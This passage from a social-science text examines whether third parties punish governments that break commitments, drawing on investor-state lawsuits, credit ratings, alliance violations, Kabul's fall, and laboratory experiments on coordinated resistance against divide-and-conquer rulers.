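Many governments have signed investment treaties that let foreign firms sue them before international tribunals. Wellhausen (2012), in *When Governments Break Contracts*, used these lawsuits as evidence of broken contracts. She tracked yearly direct investment from 1998 to 2008 for pairs of one rich country and one emerging economy. She could then check, for instance, whether French investment in Argentina fell after a French firm sued Argentina, and whether it fell after an American firm did.

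After a firm sued a government, investment from the firm's home country was $28.3 million lower the following year, about a third of the $83.2 million average flow between two countries in the data. Lawsuits by firms of other nationalities had no significant effect. Wellhausen (2015), in *Investor–State Disputes*, reports the same contrast using data from 1990 to 2008.

Wellhausen's estimate for each other nationality is only about 1% as large as her estimate for compatriots, but the margin of error allows for one about a fifth as large. If 15 other nationalities each cut their investment by a fifth as much as the victim's compatriots did, their combined cut would be three times as large. There is no sign that they did, however. When she counted lawsuits over the previous two or five years, other nationalities invested slightly more, if anything. There is some doubt about the result for compatriots,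 because it lost statistical significance when she controlled for trade agreements or military disputes, which left her with far fewer observations.

The compatriots who left had not been injured either, so their exit is a reputation spillover, though the spillover mostly stops at the victim's nationality. *The Shield of Nationality*, Wellhausen's later book, explains why in its opening chapter, *Nationality and Leverage in a Globalized World*. Firms from the same country rely on the same investment treaty and the same diplomats, and a quarrel between the two governments threatens them all. They can therefore learn something about their own risk from one firm's loss. They can also lobby together through national business associations. Both what they learn and their ability to organize push compatriots to react, and the investment figures cannot separate the two effects.

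Firms in the same industry don't always have the same interests, because one firm's loss can be its competitor's gain. In 2009, after a fire in a Russian-owned casino killed nine people, Ukraine ordered every gambling business in the country to close. The Estonian company Olympic shut its 24 casinos. A day later almost half of Ukraine's casinos seemed to be open again, including other branches of the Russian firm that owned the burned one, so Olympic's competitors had little reason to complain. Olympic waited 27 days and then sold up, claiming about $28 million in losses.

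Governments also tend to defend only their own firms. By 2012, Argentina was years late in paying $300 million that tribunals had awarded to two American companies, and President Obama suspended some of its trade benefits. No other government publicly backed him. Later that year, Argentina nationalized a Spanish-owned energy company. Spain stopped buying Argentine biodiesel, which had earned Argentina about $1 billion in 2011, but the European Union only passed a non-binding resolution. Within months, Argentina was looking for investors in Britain and elsewhere for the company it had taken. The Spanish owner accepted $5 billion in Argentine bonds in 2014, less than half of what it had demanded.

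Wellhausen, in *International Investment Law and Foreign Direct Reinvestment*, found that even firms that had sued a government between 1990 and 2015 invested in its country again at least 31% of the time.

### Why a mixture of nationalities weakens the threat

If only the victim's compatriots react, a government with investors from many countries has less to lose by offending one group. Suppose, as in the first example, that a government could gain 10 by seizing the property of a firm it no longer needs, that its other investors are worth 27 a year to it, and that its δ is 0.8. The victim's compatriots cut their investment by a third for good. If the investors come equally from two countries, the government loses 4.5 a year, which is worth 18 today, so it keeps its promise. With three countries, the loss is worth 12 today, and the government still keeps its promise. With four, the loss is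 worth only 9, so it seizes the property.

Medieval rulers had the same advantage when several foreign guilds traded in one port. The victim's home government also has less influence when its firms supply only a small part of a country's investment, and its diplomats may decide the case is not worth pursuing.

Wellhausen measured the mix of foreign investors' nationalities in 74 emerging economies between 1990 and 2008. Her index is the effective number of nationalities, 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …), where each s is one nationality's share of foreign investment. Two equal groups score 2, but a 90–10 split scores only 1.2 because squaring the shares gives the smaller group little weight. The average was 2.9, and the highest score was Ukraine's 10.6 in 2003.

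As a country's investors became more diverse, experts rated its contracts as riskier, though only by 0.115 points on a 12-point scale. More total foreign investment, by contrast, went with lower risk. Wellhausen found a much larger effect in a Belgian insurer's ratings, where a typical difference in diversity went with a two-point difference in expropriation risk on a seven-point scale. But that figure comes mainly from comparing countries in the same region, which may differ in many other ways. These ratings also reflect what experts feared, which may have been worse than what governments actually did.

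Ukraine's history fits the argument fairly well. According to *Foreign Firms and Their Diplomats in Ukraine*, another chapter of Wellhausen's book, the country's foreign investors became more diverse until about 2004 and less diverse after that. Between 1997 and 1999, the government broke its contracts with twelve American firms. It then refused for ten years to repay $17.7 million to the US agency that had insured an American investor. In the later period, it settled a long-running dispute with an American investor, kept its contract with a Norwegian one and dropped a threat against Russian investors.

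Much else changed in Ukraine around 2004, including the government, although the leaders who took power after the Orange Revolution also broke contracts. The earlier breaches may also have been expensive. By one estimate, the unpaid insurance claim of $17.7 million cost Ukraine up to $1 billion in American investment. A government that cared about the whole loss would surely have paid the claim. Ukraine's leaders may not have foreseen the loss, or they may have expected other people to bear it.

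### What bondholders make of a seizure

When a government expropriates a company's property, bondholders may worry that it will also refuse to pay its debts, but the expropriation can also give it money to pay them. Wellhausen's *Bondholders vs. Direct Investors*, which studied bond prices between 1995 and 2011, suggests that bondholders can see another investor's loss as good news. Governments that earned revenue from expropriation could enjoy lower spreads on their long-term bonds, meaning that they paid less extra interest to make up for the risk of lending to them.

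Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, reacted differently. In *Foreign asset expropriation and sovereign bond ratings in the developing world*, Biglaiser, Lee and Yoo (2025) examined ratings by Moody's and Standard & Poor's for up to 59 developing countries between 1996 and 2016. Expropriation lowered a country's rating, and direct expropriation, where the government takes over the company, lowered it much more than indirect expropriation. When Argentina nationalized the Spanish-owned energy company, both agencies warned that the country's rating might fall, and a downgrade soon followed.

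Both results can be true because they concern somewhat different acts. Wellhausen included any government action, such as a new tax or the end of a subsidy, that seriously reduced an investor's returns and led to a legal claim. Breaking a promise about taxes can raise revenue without suggesting that the government will do anything worse. An outright seizure is a more deliberate breach, so it is stronger evidence of whether the government respects contracts in general.

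The two studies also cover different lengths of time. Wellhausen looked at spreads one month or six months later, while agencies try to judge repayment over three to five years. Suppose a seizure brings in 10 at once but costs the government 4 a year in lost taxes because other companies invest less. The government is 2 ahead after two years and 2 behind after three. The difference in timing can only be part of the explanation, because anyone who buys a long-term bond and means to keep it should care about the later years, and the price should fall as soon as buyers foresee the loss.

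Biglaiser and colleagues think seizures lower a government's credit rating for two reasons. Rating agencies see a seizure as a sign that the government may not respect other contracts, and they expect it to collect less revenue as foreign investment declines. Only the first reason is a reputation spillover from one kind of contract to another. If investment falls because other companies are afraid, bondholders can expect to lose money even if they have learned nothing about the government's honesty. Belize defaulted in 2012 after taking over two utility companies, and Moody's attributed the default to the bills from those takeovers.

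Rating agencies can also spread the effects of a breach. They treat expropriation as a risk in their published methods, and a bond buyer who relies on a lowered rating may charge the government more without knowing that it seized a mine. A lower rating is much weaker than a guild's embargo because nobody has to obey it, but it does not require each lender to investigate every company's complaint.

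The benefits of good treatment may also spread from one group of creditors to another. Donaldson, Kremens and Piacentino (2022), in *Sovereign Bond Restructuring*, found that committing not to renegotiate one class of bonds raised the value of other classes as well, even though the commitment could leave holders of those other bonds with more of the loss in a crisis. All of these creditors held bonds, however, so the result is little evidence that a promise to bondholders would reassure the owner of a mine.

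### Partners with something to lose

A firm can also have defenders who do not care about the government's reputation. In *Under One Roof* (Johns and Wellhausen 2016), these defenders are the firm's suppliers and customers, who lose business if the government seizes the firm. They have reason to protest even if they are certain the government will never break a contract with them.

In October 2014, during a tax dispute, Romania seized assets of the Russian oil company Lukoil. Lukoil closed its refinery there, and the government then threatened to nationalize it. Lukoil's filling stations depended on the refinery's fuel and bought electricity from another Lukoil company that was investing in wind and solar power. The dispute also involved an independent Romanian firm that stored and transported the refinery's oil. The Russian ambassador warned Romania about the damage to this whole chain of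 businesses, and within a week the refinery reopened. The warning's effect is hard to judge, because the ambassador's involvement alone may have worried Romania.

Johns and Wellhausen predict that governments will treat a firm better if other firms in the country depend on it more. A firm with a few heavily dependent partners is safer than one with many loosely connected partners, even if the partners' total loss from a seizure would be the same. Suppose a seizure would cost a firm's partners 10 in total, and lobbying against it would cost 2. A single partner would lobby, since it stands to lose all 10. Ten partners would lose only 1 each, so none would lobby alone, and each would hope that the others did.

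Johns and Wellhausen used three tests of the theory that supply-chain links protect foreign firms. American investors brought fewer legal claims against the government in countries where American companies had more supply-chain activity. A survey of American subsidiaries in Russia and interviews with 14 executives and officials in Azerbaijan also supported the theory. In Azerbaijan, the oil company BP and its network of suppliers had good relations with the government, while a Turkish power company that had relied on political connections lost its business and sued in 2006. But BP was also far more valuable to Azerbaijan, so its suppliers may not explain much of the difference. Across the tests, Johns and Wellhausen found less support for their prediction that more valuable firms would be safer.

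In the inequality g ≤ γ(v + s·V), these links can protect a firm even if its own contribution, v, is close to zero. The ruler loses part of V because its other counterparts earn less without the firm, whether or not they still trust the ruler. A small supplier of a part that nobody else makes could be quite safe until its customers find another supplier or learn to make the part themselves.

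## What other states do after a broken alliance or peace commitment

*Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009) reviews studies by the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and her co-authors of when states break alliances. In bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, the risk that a member would break the treaty for its own advantage was 128% higher once a member had gained a new ally outside it. A change in a member's military strength raised the risk by 152%. Before 1945, great powers were prone to break their promises to weak allies, while weak states mostly kept theirs to great powers.

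States kept about three quarters of the alliance promises that a war triggered. If they did so partly for fear of losing other allies, states that break alliances should have trouble forming new ones.

### New allies after a violation

Most earlier research on states' reputations studied crises, in which threats are often vague. Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) studied alliances instead, because a treaty publicly sets out what each side has promised. It found that leaders who had violated an alliance were less likely to form new ones. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), by Mark Crescenzi and colleagues, used treaties from 1816 to 2000 and tracked each state's record rather than its current leader's, giving older conduct less weight. It found that states with a record of keeping their agreements were significantly more likely to join later alliances.

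Breaking a bilateral treaty harms only the other party, so most of the violator's potential allies lose nothing. A reputation spillover occurs if they avoid allying with the violator because of the breach.

Most violators still find new allies, however. Kimball and Alatassi examined 60 states that had belonged to alliances that ended before 1950. Of the 18 that had violated an alliance, 17 (94%) formed another after 1949, compared with 31 of the 42 (74%) that had not. This result is compatible with Gibler's, although Kimball and Alatassi take it as evidence against him. Gibler found that violators were less likely to form alliances while the same leader was in office. Kimball and Alatassi counted any new alliance over the next half-century, a period that extended long after those leaders had left office. Their violators probably also included powerful states that others wanted as allies regardless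 of their record.

Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, doubt that a country's reputation resets when its leader changes, because alliances usually outlast the people who sign them. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found support for this view in military disputes, where a new leader did not erase the effects of having backed down.

Other states also seem to consider when a violation happened. *How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) found that states were more willing to ally with a country that had broken an alliance when many others were breaking theirs than with one that had broken an alliance in easier times. Bayes' rule explains why. In the earlier example, a breach cut the estimated chance that a ruler was trustworthy from 80% to 29%. If trustworthy states break 30% of their promises during a general war and the rest break 60%,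 a breach lowers the estimate only to 67%.

Each violation makes the next look less like a sign of bad character, so a state that wants to drop a useless ally has a reason to wait until others are dropping theirs. One violation could also make others more likely.

### The promises nobody made

These comparisons leave out the alliances that never formed because one side expected the other to renege. A state that nobody trusts may receive no alliance offers, so it would have no violations on record, just like a state that has kept every promise.

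Suppose 100 states have no violations on record. Other states trust 80 of them, and half of those 80 gain an ally over the next decade. Nobody will sign a treaty with the other 20, so 40 of the 100 gain an ally. If 30% of known violators also gain one, a violation seems to lower a state's chances by 10 percentage points, but the difference between violators and trusted states is 20 points. Narang and LeVeck acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a state with no violations may never have had to honor a commitment.

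States also choose what to promise. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders promise less because they face severe consequences for breaking their word. In treaties signed between 1815 and 2003, alliances among democracies were more likely to require members to consult each other in a crisis, rather than commit them in advance to fight. If the states with the most to lose avoid promises they might break, the penalty measured after broken promises is again smaller than the one that deters those states.

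A bias in the other direction can arise when a state leaves an alliance because it has decided to stay out of other countries' wars. It will form fewer alliances afterwards even if everyone still trusts it, and a researcher may mistake its lack of interest for rejection. Researchers can't tell the two apart from records of signed treaties, which don't show whether a state refused offers or never received them.

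### Allies who stay but protect themselves

A wary state that still needs an unreliable partner's army can sign the alliance and try to limit the damage if the partner doesn't send troops.

States can respond to a broken commitment by writing stricter treaties. Mattes looked for three kinds of protection in bilateral alliances from 1919 to 2001. The members could define more precisely when they had to help, which leaves less room for excuses. They could tie the alliance to cooperation on another subject, such as trade, so that a state that abandoned its ally would risk losing that cooperation too. Or they could set up joint military institutions, which are expensive to create and make it harder for either side to back out quietly. Partners with a history of violations were more likely to accept such terms, but mainly when the two sides were about equally strong. A great power that abandons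 a small state may therefore lose the trust of others but still get much the same treaties from them as before.

States can also depend less on any one ally. Narang and LeVeck compare a state's alliances to an investor's portfolio, in which a few bad investments do less harm if there are many others. If an ally has a 60% chance of keeping its word, adding a second ally with the same chance raises the probability that at least one will help to 84%, provided the two would fail for unrelated reasons. If the same emergency would stop both from helping, the probability stays at 60%.

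Narang and LeVeck counted each state's past violations, using 71 broken bilateral alliances from 1919 to 1989. A state's new alliance was about 4% more likely to have at least three members for each of the state's past violations. Members' violations were also less likely to coincide in these larger alliances than in bilateral ones. States with an unreliable bilateral ally had about 5% more bilateral alliances in total for each past violation by their least reliable partner. That is roughly one extra alliance for every seven or eight states with an unreliable ally.

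Narang and LeVeck are cautious about the last result because a state with many allies is more likely to have an unreliable one by chance. They also found that the less reliable members of an alliance usually had more military power, and they think this is because other members demand a larger contribution from them to make up for the risk. But great powers may break more promises because they can get away with it, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody demanded anything.

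These adjustments hurt the violator much less than losing its allies would. If all nine other counterparts in the first example stayed but each became worth 5% less, the ruler would lose 5.4 in present value, well below the 10 it gained from the breach.

Hedging may even put other allies at risk of being abandoned, because a state that adds partners when one proves unreliable can more easily do without any of the others. Leeds's finding about new outside allies suggests that some states do drop allies when they have others to rely on.

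### Broken promises of peace

States also make promises to their rivals. A country that demands territory, for instance, may promise to ask for nothing more if it gets it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a threat works only if the target believes such a promise. A target that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to give in. Strong states have particular trouble making these promises believable, because they could easily make another demand.

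In one example, Muammar al-Gadhafi repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him before he gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003. In 2011, when he no longer had the program to bargain with, the United States joined a military intervention against his government. North Korea said publicly that this showed it should keep its own nuclear weapons, though it had already tested two by then and may only have been looking for a justification.

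In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan, and promises peaceful relations in return. Some participants read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, while others read that China had since pressed Vietnam for more.

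Participants who read that China had kept its agreement with Vietnam rated its promise to the United States about 0.34 points more credible on a five-point scale, and were about 13% less willing to resist the demand. China's treatment of Vietnam did not affect how seriously participants took its threat. Telling participants that China had military superiority in the region made its promise about 0.2 points less credible.

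This resembles the kind of spillover that might protect a dispensable counterpart. Vietnam is much weaker than the United States, yet Americans treated its experience as relevant to them. Downs and Jones might reply that the two disputes were very similar, since both concerned islands and a promise not to ask for more. It is also unclear how much of the reaction was to the broken promise. A China that pressures Vietnam is more aggressive as well as less honest, so people might have distrusted it even if it had never signed an agreement.

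An experiment in May 2024 separated the effect of a broken commitment from that of a military build-up. The researcher registered the hypotheses and measures in advance and recruited 1,515 American adults. Each read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up at some point in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, either China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. Since everyone read about a build-up, any difference between the two halves came from being told about the broken commitment.

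The participants then rated how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments. Learning of the broken promise lowered China's rating by 0.40 points on a four-point scale and Japan's by 0.16. The share who thought they were likely to believe future commitments fell by 18 percentage points for China and 5 for Japan, though the drop for Japan was not quite statistically significant. Americans may have welcomed a stronger Japan and so excused its broken promise, which would fit Mercer's claim that people blame character mainly for conduct they dislike.

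Their willingness to work with either government was not reliably lower. Each group had about 380 people, enough to detect fairly small effects, so a large loss of cooperation would probably have shown up. Results on other measures, including trust in the government and support for its new policy, were mixed, and China did no worse than Japan on them.

People can reasonably doubt a government's promises and still cooperate with it when they don't have to rely on those promises, like the merchants who sell grain to a distrusted ruler for cash. However, both experiments asked members of the public about imaginary events. Officials know more about each country's record and would have to live with the consequences of refusing to cooperate.

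### After the fall of Kabul

In February 2020, the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops from Afghanistan. By leaving, it kept a promise to an enemy but abandoned a partner, the Afghan government. Kabul fell on August 15, 2021, much sooner than Washington had expected.

Several allied officials were openly alarmed, according to reactions collected by PolitiFact. Latvia's defense minister thought the West, and Europe in particular, now looked weaker, and the European Union's foreign policy chief called the events a catastrophe for Western credibility. But Latvia remained in NATO, the American-led military alliance, and had no other protector of comparable strength.

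Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, estimate that public approval of American leadership also dropped by 4.7 percentage points after Kabul fell. They used Gallup interviews with 17,258 people in 24 countries during the month before and the month after, and allowed for existing trends and differences between countries. By comparison, approval had risen by 12 points when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump in January 2021. Approval of Russia and China did not rise as approval of the United States fell.

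It is hard to tell how much of this drop was lost trust. Gallup asked whether people approved of the job American leaders were doing, and someone who had watched the chaotic evacuation could think those leaders incompetent without expecting them to break a treaty. Only three of the 24 countries (Lithuania, North Macedonia and Turkey) belonged to NATO, so the survey also provides little evidence about America's main allies.

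In *Remember Kabul?*, Kim, Byun and Ko (2023) studied allies' confidence more directly, using survey experiments in the United States, South Korea and China. Americans tended to think that abandoning Afghanistan would damage their country's credibility in East Asia. The East Asian participants did not agree, and some became more confident in American commitments. Myrick and Marble explain that South Koreans were reassured when they considered that leaving Afghanistan might free American resources for their region.

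If a ruler has limited soldiers or money, abandoning one partner leaves more for the rest. In the inequality g ≤ γ(v + s·V), s can then be negative even if everyone has a lower opinion of the ruler's honesty. This puts a dispensable ally at risk if defending it takes many soldiers or much money, because the other allies might prefer the ruler to drop it. A dispensable counterpart that takes almost no soldiers or money to protect would not face this danger, since abandoning it would free almost nothing for the others.

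Allies' actions are usually better evidence than their statements, but they can be just as hard to interpret. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, then resumed both after about a week. That June, NATO's members agreed to raise spending on defense and related needs to 5% of GDP by 2035. They may have done so partly because they trusted the United States less. But Russia was still at war with Ukraine, and President Trump had demanded the same 5%, so a country could have agreed in order to keep American protection. Denmark, a NATO member, also had a reason to distrust the United States that was separate from Ukraine, because in January 2025 Trump had refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark.

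A search for other sources of protection is a clearer sign of distrust. In March 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, opened a debate about whether France's nuclear weapons could help protect its European allies, who would have little need for them if they were sure of American protection. But replacing American forces would take years, and until then even very worried allies have reason to keep cooperating with the United States.

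## Whether other subjects resist when one group's rights are broken

A lender that distrusts a ruler can put its money elsewhere, but most subjects cannot easily leave. To resist, they have to withhold taxes, disobey orders or revolt, all of which are dangerous to do alone. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models this as a game between a ruler and two groups of subjects. The ruler loses power only if both groups resist.

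### Exploiting one group with the other's consent

Cason and Mui (2012) assign numerical payoffs to the game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. Each cell below lists the payoffs to the ruler, group A and group B, in that order.

| The ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect both groups | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
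| Exploit A and pay B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploit both groups | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler exploits A, A loses 6, of which 3 is destroyed, 2 goes to the ruler and 1 goes to B. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

If they play only once, B gets 9 by standing aside and 7 by helping A. A can foresee this and gives in, because resisting alone would leave it with 1 instead of 2. The ruler gets 8, more than the 6 it would get by behaving well. This outcome is stable because none of the three can gain by changing course alone, even though their combined total is 19 instead of 22.

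The ruler would earn more by exploiting both groups, but then each group would want to resist if it expected the other to. Sparing B removes their common interest in resisting. The payment to B isn't essential, since without it B would still get 8 by standing aside and only 7 by helping the other group resist.

If the game continues indefinitely, B may have a selfish reason to help. Suppose each group resists a breach against either of them, provided the other has always done the same. Once a group has stood aside, they never help each other again and the ruler exploits both. B then compares 9 now and 2 a year afterwards with 7 now and 8 a year afterwards. It will help A if

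9 + 2γ ≤ 7 + 8γ

which holds if γ is at least 1/3, or δ at least 1/4. A larger bribe would not change this much. The ruler makes no profit if it gives B all 3 units it took, and B would refuse any smaller bribe if its δ were at least 0.4. A would then be as safe as if the ruler had to attack both groups at once.

But the bad arrangement can also last forever, however patient everyone is. If the ruler always exploits A and B never helps, regardless of what has happened before, A gains nothing by resisting alone and B loses by joining. B's choice depends on whether it expects to receive 2 or 9 a year after standing aside.

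### What a charter adds

In the game, everyone can see when the ruler has exploited A, but real subjects may disagree about whether a new tax or an arrest breaks a promise. A gets 2 for giving in, 7 for resisting with B's help and 1 for resisting alone, so A should resist only if it thinks B has at least a one-in-six chance of joining. If A expects B to consider the tax lawful, A will put up with it. Weingast therefore treats policing rights as a coordination problem, and a difficult one because citizens are in different positions.

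A written charter or constitution can help two groups of subjects resist together by defining in advance what counts as a breach. If a charter forbids the king to tax anyone without an assembly's consent, both groups know when he has broken it, and each knows that the other knows. They can then agree to treat a breach against either as a breach against both.

Dragu and Polborn (2021) note that Jean Bodin, Thomas Hobbes and John Austin all thought it incoherent to say that law limits a government, because the government would have to bind itself. A charter avoids this difficulty if people use it to judge when to expect support from one another. Dragu and Polborn reason similarly about the administrators a government relies on, whose expectations of one another depend partly on publicly known legal limits.

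None of this gives B a reason to care about A. If B expects 9 a year for standing aside, a clearer charter only makes the violation of A's rights more obvious. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), which Weingast wrote with Gillian Hadfield, distinguishes the shared standard people need to coordinate their punishment of a violator from the incentive they need to take part.

Weingast applies the game to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II, with Tory support, attacked the charters of many towns to weaken his Whig opponents. His successor, James II, then attacked the Tories' own positions in local government. Root (1994), in *The Fountain of Privilege*, reports that James revised the list of magistrates in every county in 1687, and that after further changes in 1688 he had replaced at least three quarters of the magistrates in many counties. Whigs and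 Tories helped bring in a new king and queen, and in 1689 the Declaration of Rights listed things a monarch must not do.

The Declaration came after the two parties had resisted James together, so it cannot explain why they did. He had already injured both of them when they resisted, as in the bottom row of the table. The Declaration would matter more if a later king injured only one party.

### Bystanders in the laboratory

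Cason and Mui had students at an American and an Australian university play the game for money, in groups of one leader and two responders. The instructions used neutral labels instead of words such as "exploit" and "resist". In total, 522 people took part, including those in an earlier experiment whose results Cason and Mui reused.

In some sessions the groups changed every period, while in others they stayed together for 8 periods, for 50, or for a random number averaging 8. In about half the sessions, the responders could tell each other before acting whether they intended to resist. These messages were not binding, and the leader could not see them.

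In the first ten periods, some leaders tried to exploit both responders, who defeated 69% of these attempts by resisting together. After that, leaders exploited only one responder in more than 95% of breaches and paid the other, as in the table's middle row.

The next table shows how often both responders resisted when the leader exploited only one of them, and how often leaders committed breaches at all. It leaves out the first 20 periods, when people were still learning the game.

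| How long groups stayed together | Joint resistance without messages | Joint resistance with messages | Breach rate without messages | Breach rate with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| 8 periods | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Random, 8 on average | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| 50 periods | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |

Victims resisted about 30–60% of the time, and the paid bystanders about 10–30%. So some bystanders were willing to lose money to help a victim, even when the groups changed every period, but too few to deter most leaders. If a leader considers only the current period, exploiting one responder is profitable unless the chance of joint resistance is above 25%, because 8 × 0.75 = 6. The chance was well below that in most versions of the experiment.

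Everyone in these experiments knew exactly what the leader had done, so the responders already had the shared knowledge of a breach that a charter is meant to provide. Most bystanders still did not resist, which is fairly direct evidence that a clear definition of a breach is not enough to make them do so.

A real ruler might be easier to deter than the leaders in the experiment, because he might lose his throne for good, whereas they lost one period's earnings when resistance succeeded. With δ at 0.8, a 6% chance of losing everything would cancel out the gain from a breach. But real subjects risk much more than students do, so they might resist less often.

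Playing repeatedly with the same people reduced breaches less than Weingast's trigger strategies might suggest. Breaches became clearly less common only when groups stayed together for 50 periods. One reason is that the leader could retaliate too. Cason and Mui found nine eight-period games in which the leader kept committing breaches and only the bystander had resisted in the first period. In eight of them, the leader made that bystander the next victim. A bystander who resists therefore risks taking the victim's place without knowing whether the victim would help in return.

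Cason and Mui tested whether fear of retaliation discourages resistance by shuffling the responders' labels every period, so that a leader could not tell who had resisted before. Without any messages, bystanders' resistance rose from 12.8% to 30.2%, and joint resistance nearly tripled, to 24.8%. These bystanders were paid as much as those whose labels stayed fixed, so fear of retaliation must have been holding some people back.

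Private messages helped subjects resist together because they showed victims which bystanders were willing to act. Joint resistance followed about 2% of the time when only the victim announced an intention to resist, and 59% of the time when the bystander did too. The bystander's message mattered more, presumably because people already expected victims to want to resist. Messages also made lone resistance less common.

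In a later experiment, Cason and Mui (2015, *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*) found that joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when free-form messages replaced more restrictive ones. Perhaps people used the free-form messages to persuade reluctant bystanders as well as to find willing ones. Cason and Mui (2015, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*) also had a group of people make each player's decisions. Resistance and breaches were as common as when individuals played, which is some reassurance that the results might carry over to organized groups of subjects.

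If private messages are this useful to subjects, rulers have good reason to read them. A ruler who knows who has offered to help a victim can retaliate before the two act. Cason and Mui cite China's requirement that users of microblogs, its equivalent of Twitter, register under their real names with official documents.

The effect of paying bystanders is harder to judge because the 2012 experiment never varied the payment. In the nearest comparison, joint resistance was 69% when leaders injured both responders. It was 7.1% when leaders injured one and paid the other, in groups that changed every period and could not send messages. However, the first figure comes from the opening periods and the second from later ones. The bystander in the second case had also escaped injury, which in theory is enough to stop a selfish person from resisting, even without payment.

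Rates of joint resistance varied widely between sessions, which the averages don't show. When groups stayed together for 50 periods and could exchange messages, the rate was 89% in one session and zero in another. This fits the theory, in which the same payoffs can support either mutual defense or lasting exploitation. Some groups also stopped their leader early, so they had fewer breaches left to resist. In two of the versions with messages, joint resistance was about twice as common in a group's first three periods as it was later.

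### Why the French crown kept its promises to corporate bodies

Before the Revolution of 1789, French guilds, towns, village communities and associations of royal officeholders had legal privileges that the king had granted or confirmed. Root (1989) argued in *Tying the King's Hands* that these corporate bodies flourished under absolute monarchy and helped it function. Historians had commonly assumed that the monarchy wanted to get rid of them as it centralized power.

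Privileged corporate bodies, such as towns, helped fund the crown largely by borrowing for the king. People were reluctant to lend to him directly because he was above the law and had often refused to pay his debts, but they could take a corporate body to court. *Good Offices* (Potter 2000) describes how these bodies found private lenders for the crown and guaranteed them against a royal default. For instance, the king might give a town the right to tax goods passing through its gates so that it could borrow against the revenue on his behalf.

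The royal secretaries show how much difference organization made. They had bought offices that involved little work but gave them noble status and exemption from taxes. Four times between 1701 and 1707, the crown threatened to take away their privileges and salaries unless they paid more, and each time they paid. In the 1720s they began to borrow from the public as a body, with each member's liability limited to the value of his office. After that, the king could raise money from them more cheaply, but he also had more to lose by mistreating them.

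The king could still have revoked one body's privileges while borrowing through the others. Root argues that he hesitated because each body was valuable in its own right. The crown could replace one family of financiers with a rival family more easily than it could replace a corporation of several hundred families. If it broke the corporation's charter, the members' offices, which secured further loans to the king, would lose value. In the inequality g ≤ γ(v + s·V), the restraint comes mainly from v, the value of the injured body.

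The General Farms, a company that collected about half of France's taxes, is the clearest example of a group that could defend itself without the support of the guilds or the towns. In 1741 it lent the king 25 million livres at 5.5% interest, using money it had borrowed from the public. Johnson argues in *The Cost of Credibility* that the company could credibly threaten to withhold funds after a default because the crown depended on it for both taxes and loans. A village community could make no such threat, and nothing in Root's explanation suggests that the General Farms would have given up its business with the king to defend a village.

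Root also compares officeholders with people who owned the crown's perpetual annuities. The king owed both groups a yearly payment, and both lost money when he paid late. The annuity owners were too scattered to organize, and Root thinks this helps explain why offices held their value better. But annuities changed hands privately and their prices have not survived, so the difference is hard to measure.

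There is some evidence that other lenders became more cautious when the French king broke his word. When the crown put financiers on trial to cancel its debts to them, the survivors demanded higher interest and more expensive guarantees. The crown still held such trials repeatedly because it assumed it could find new lenders. The parlements, courts whose consent it needed for new taxes, were a more serious obstacle. Their members would have objected if the king had sold many new offices in the 1780s, but Root attributes this to fear that their own offices would lose value.

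England went further towards pooling its lenders' power. Root cites Weingast's argument that the Bank of England, as the main channel for lending to the government, could enforce a credit boycott after a default. The courts could stop the government from borrowing elsewhere, so lenders were less likely to undercut the boycott than merchants were to evade a guild's embargo. Interest on English government bonds fell from 10% in 1689 to 3% during the eighteenth century, although Parliament also reassured lenders by voting a specific tax to repay each loan.

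By the late eighteenth century many of the French bodies that lent to the king were insolvent, but he could neither reform nor abolish them because they still managed so much of the money he depended on.

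## What happens when counterparts become dispensable one after another

In the first example, a ruler's need for nine counterparts protected a tenth that it no longer needed. Now suppose the ruler stops needing the nine as well, one more each year. Each is worth 3 a year to the ruler until then, and the ruler's δ is 0.8. The ruler can gain 10 by seizing the property of a counterpart it has stopped needing, but all the others will then leave for good.

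If the ruler needs n counterparts this year, it will need n − 1 next year, n − 2 the year after, and so on. The present value of what it loses by a breach is therefore

3[δ(n − 1) + δ²(n − 2) + … + δⁿ⁻¹]

With nine still useful, this comes to 56, about half the 108 it would lose if it were going to need all nine forever.

| Counterparts the ruler still needs | Loss from a breach | Gain from robbing one dispensable counterpart | Gain from robbing all the dispensable ones |
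|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 56 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 37 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 28 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 70 |

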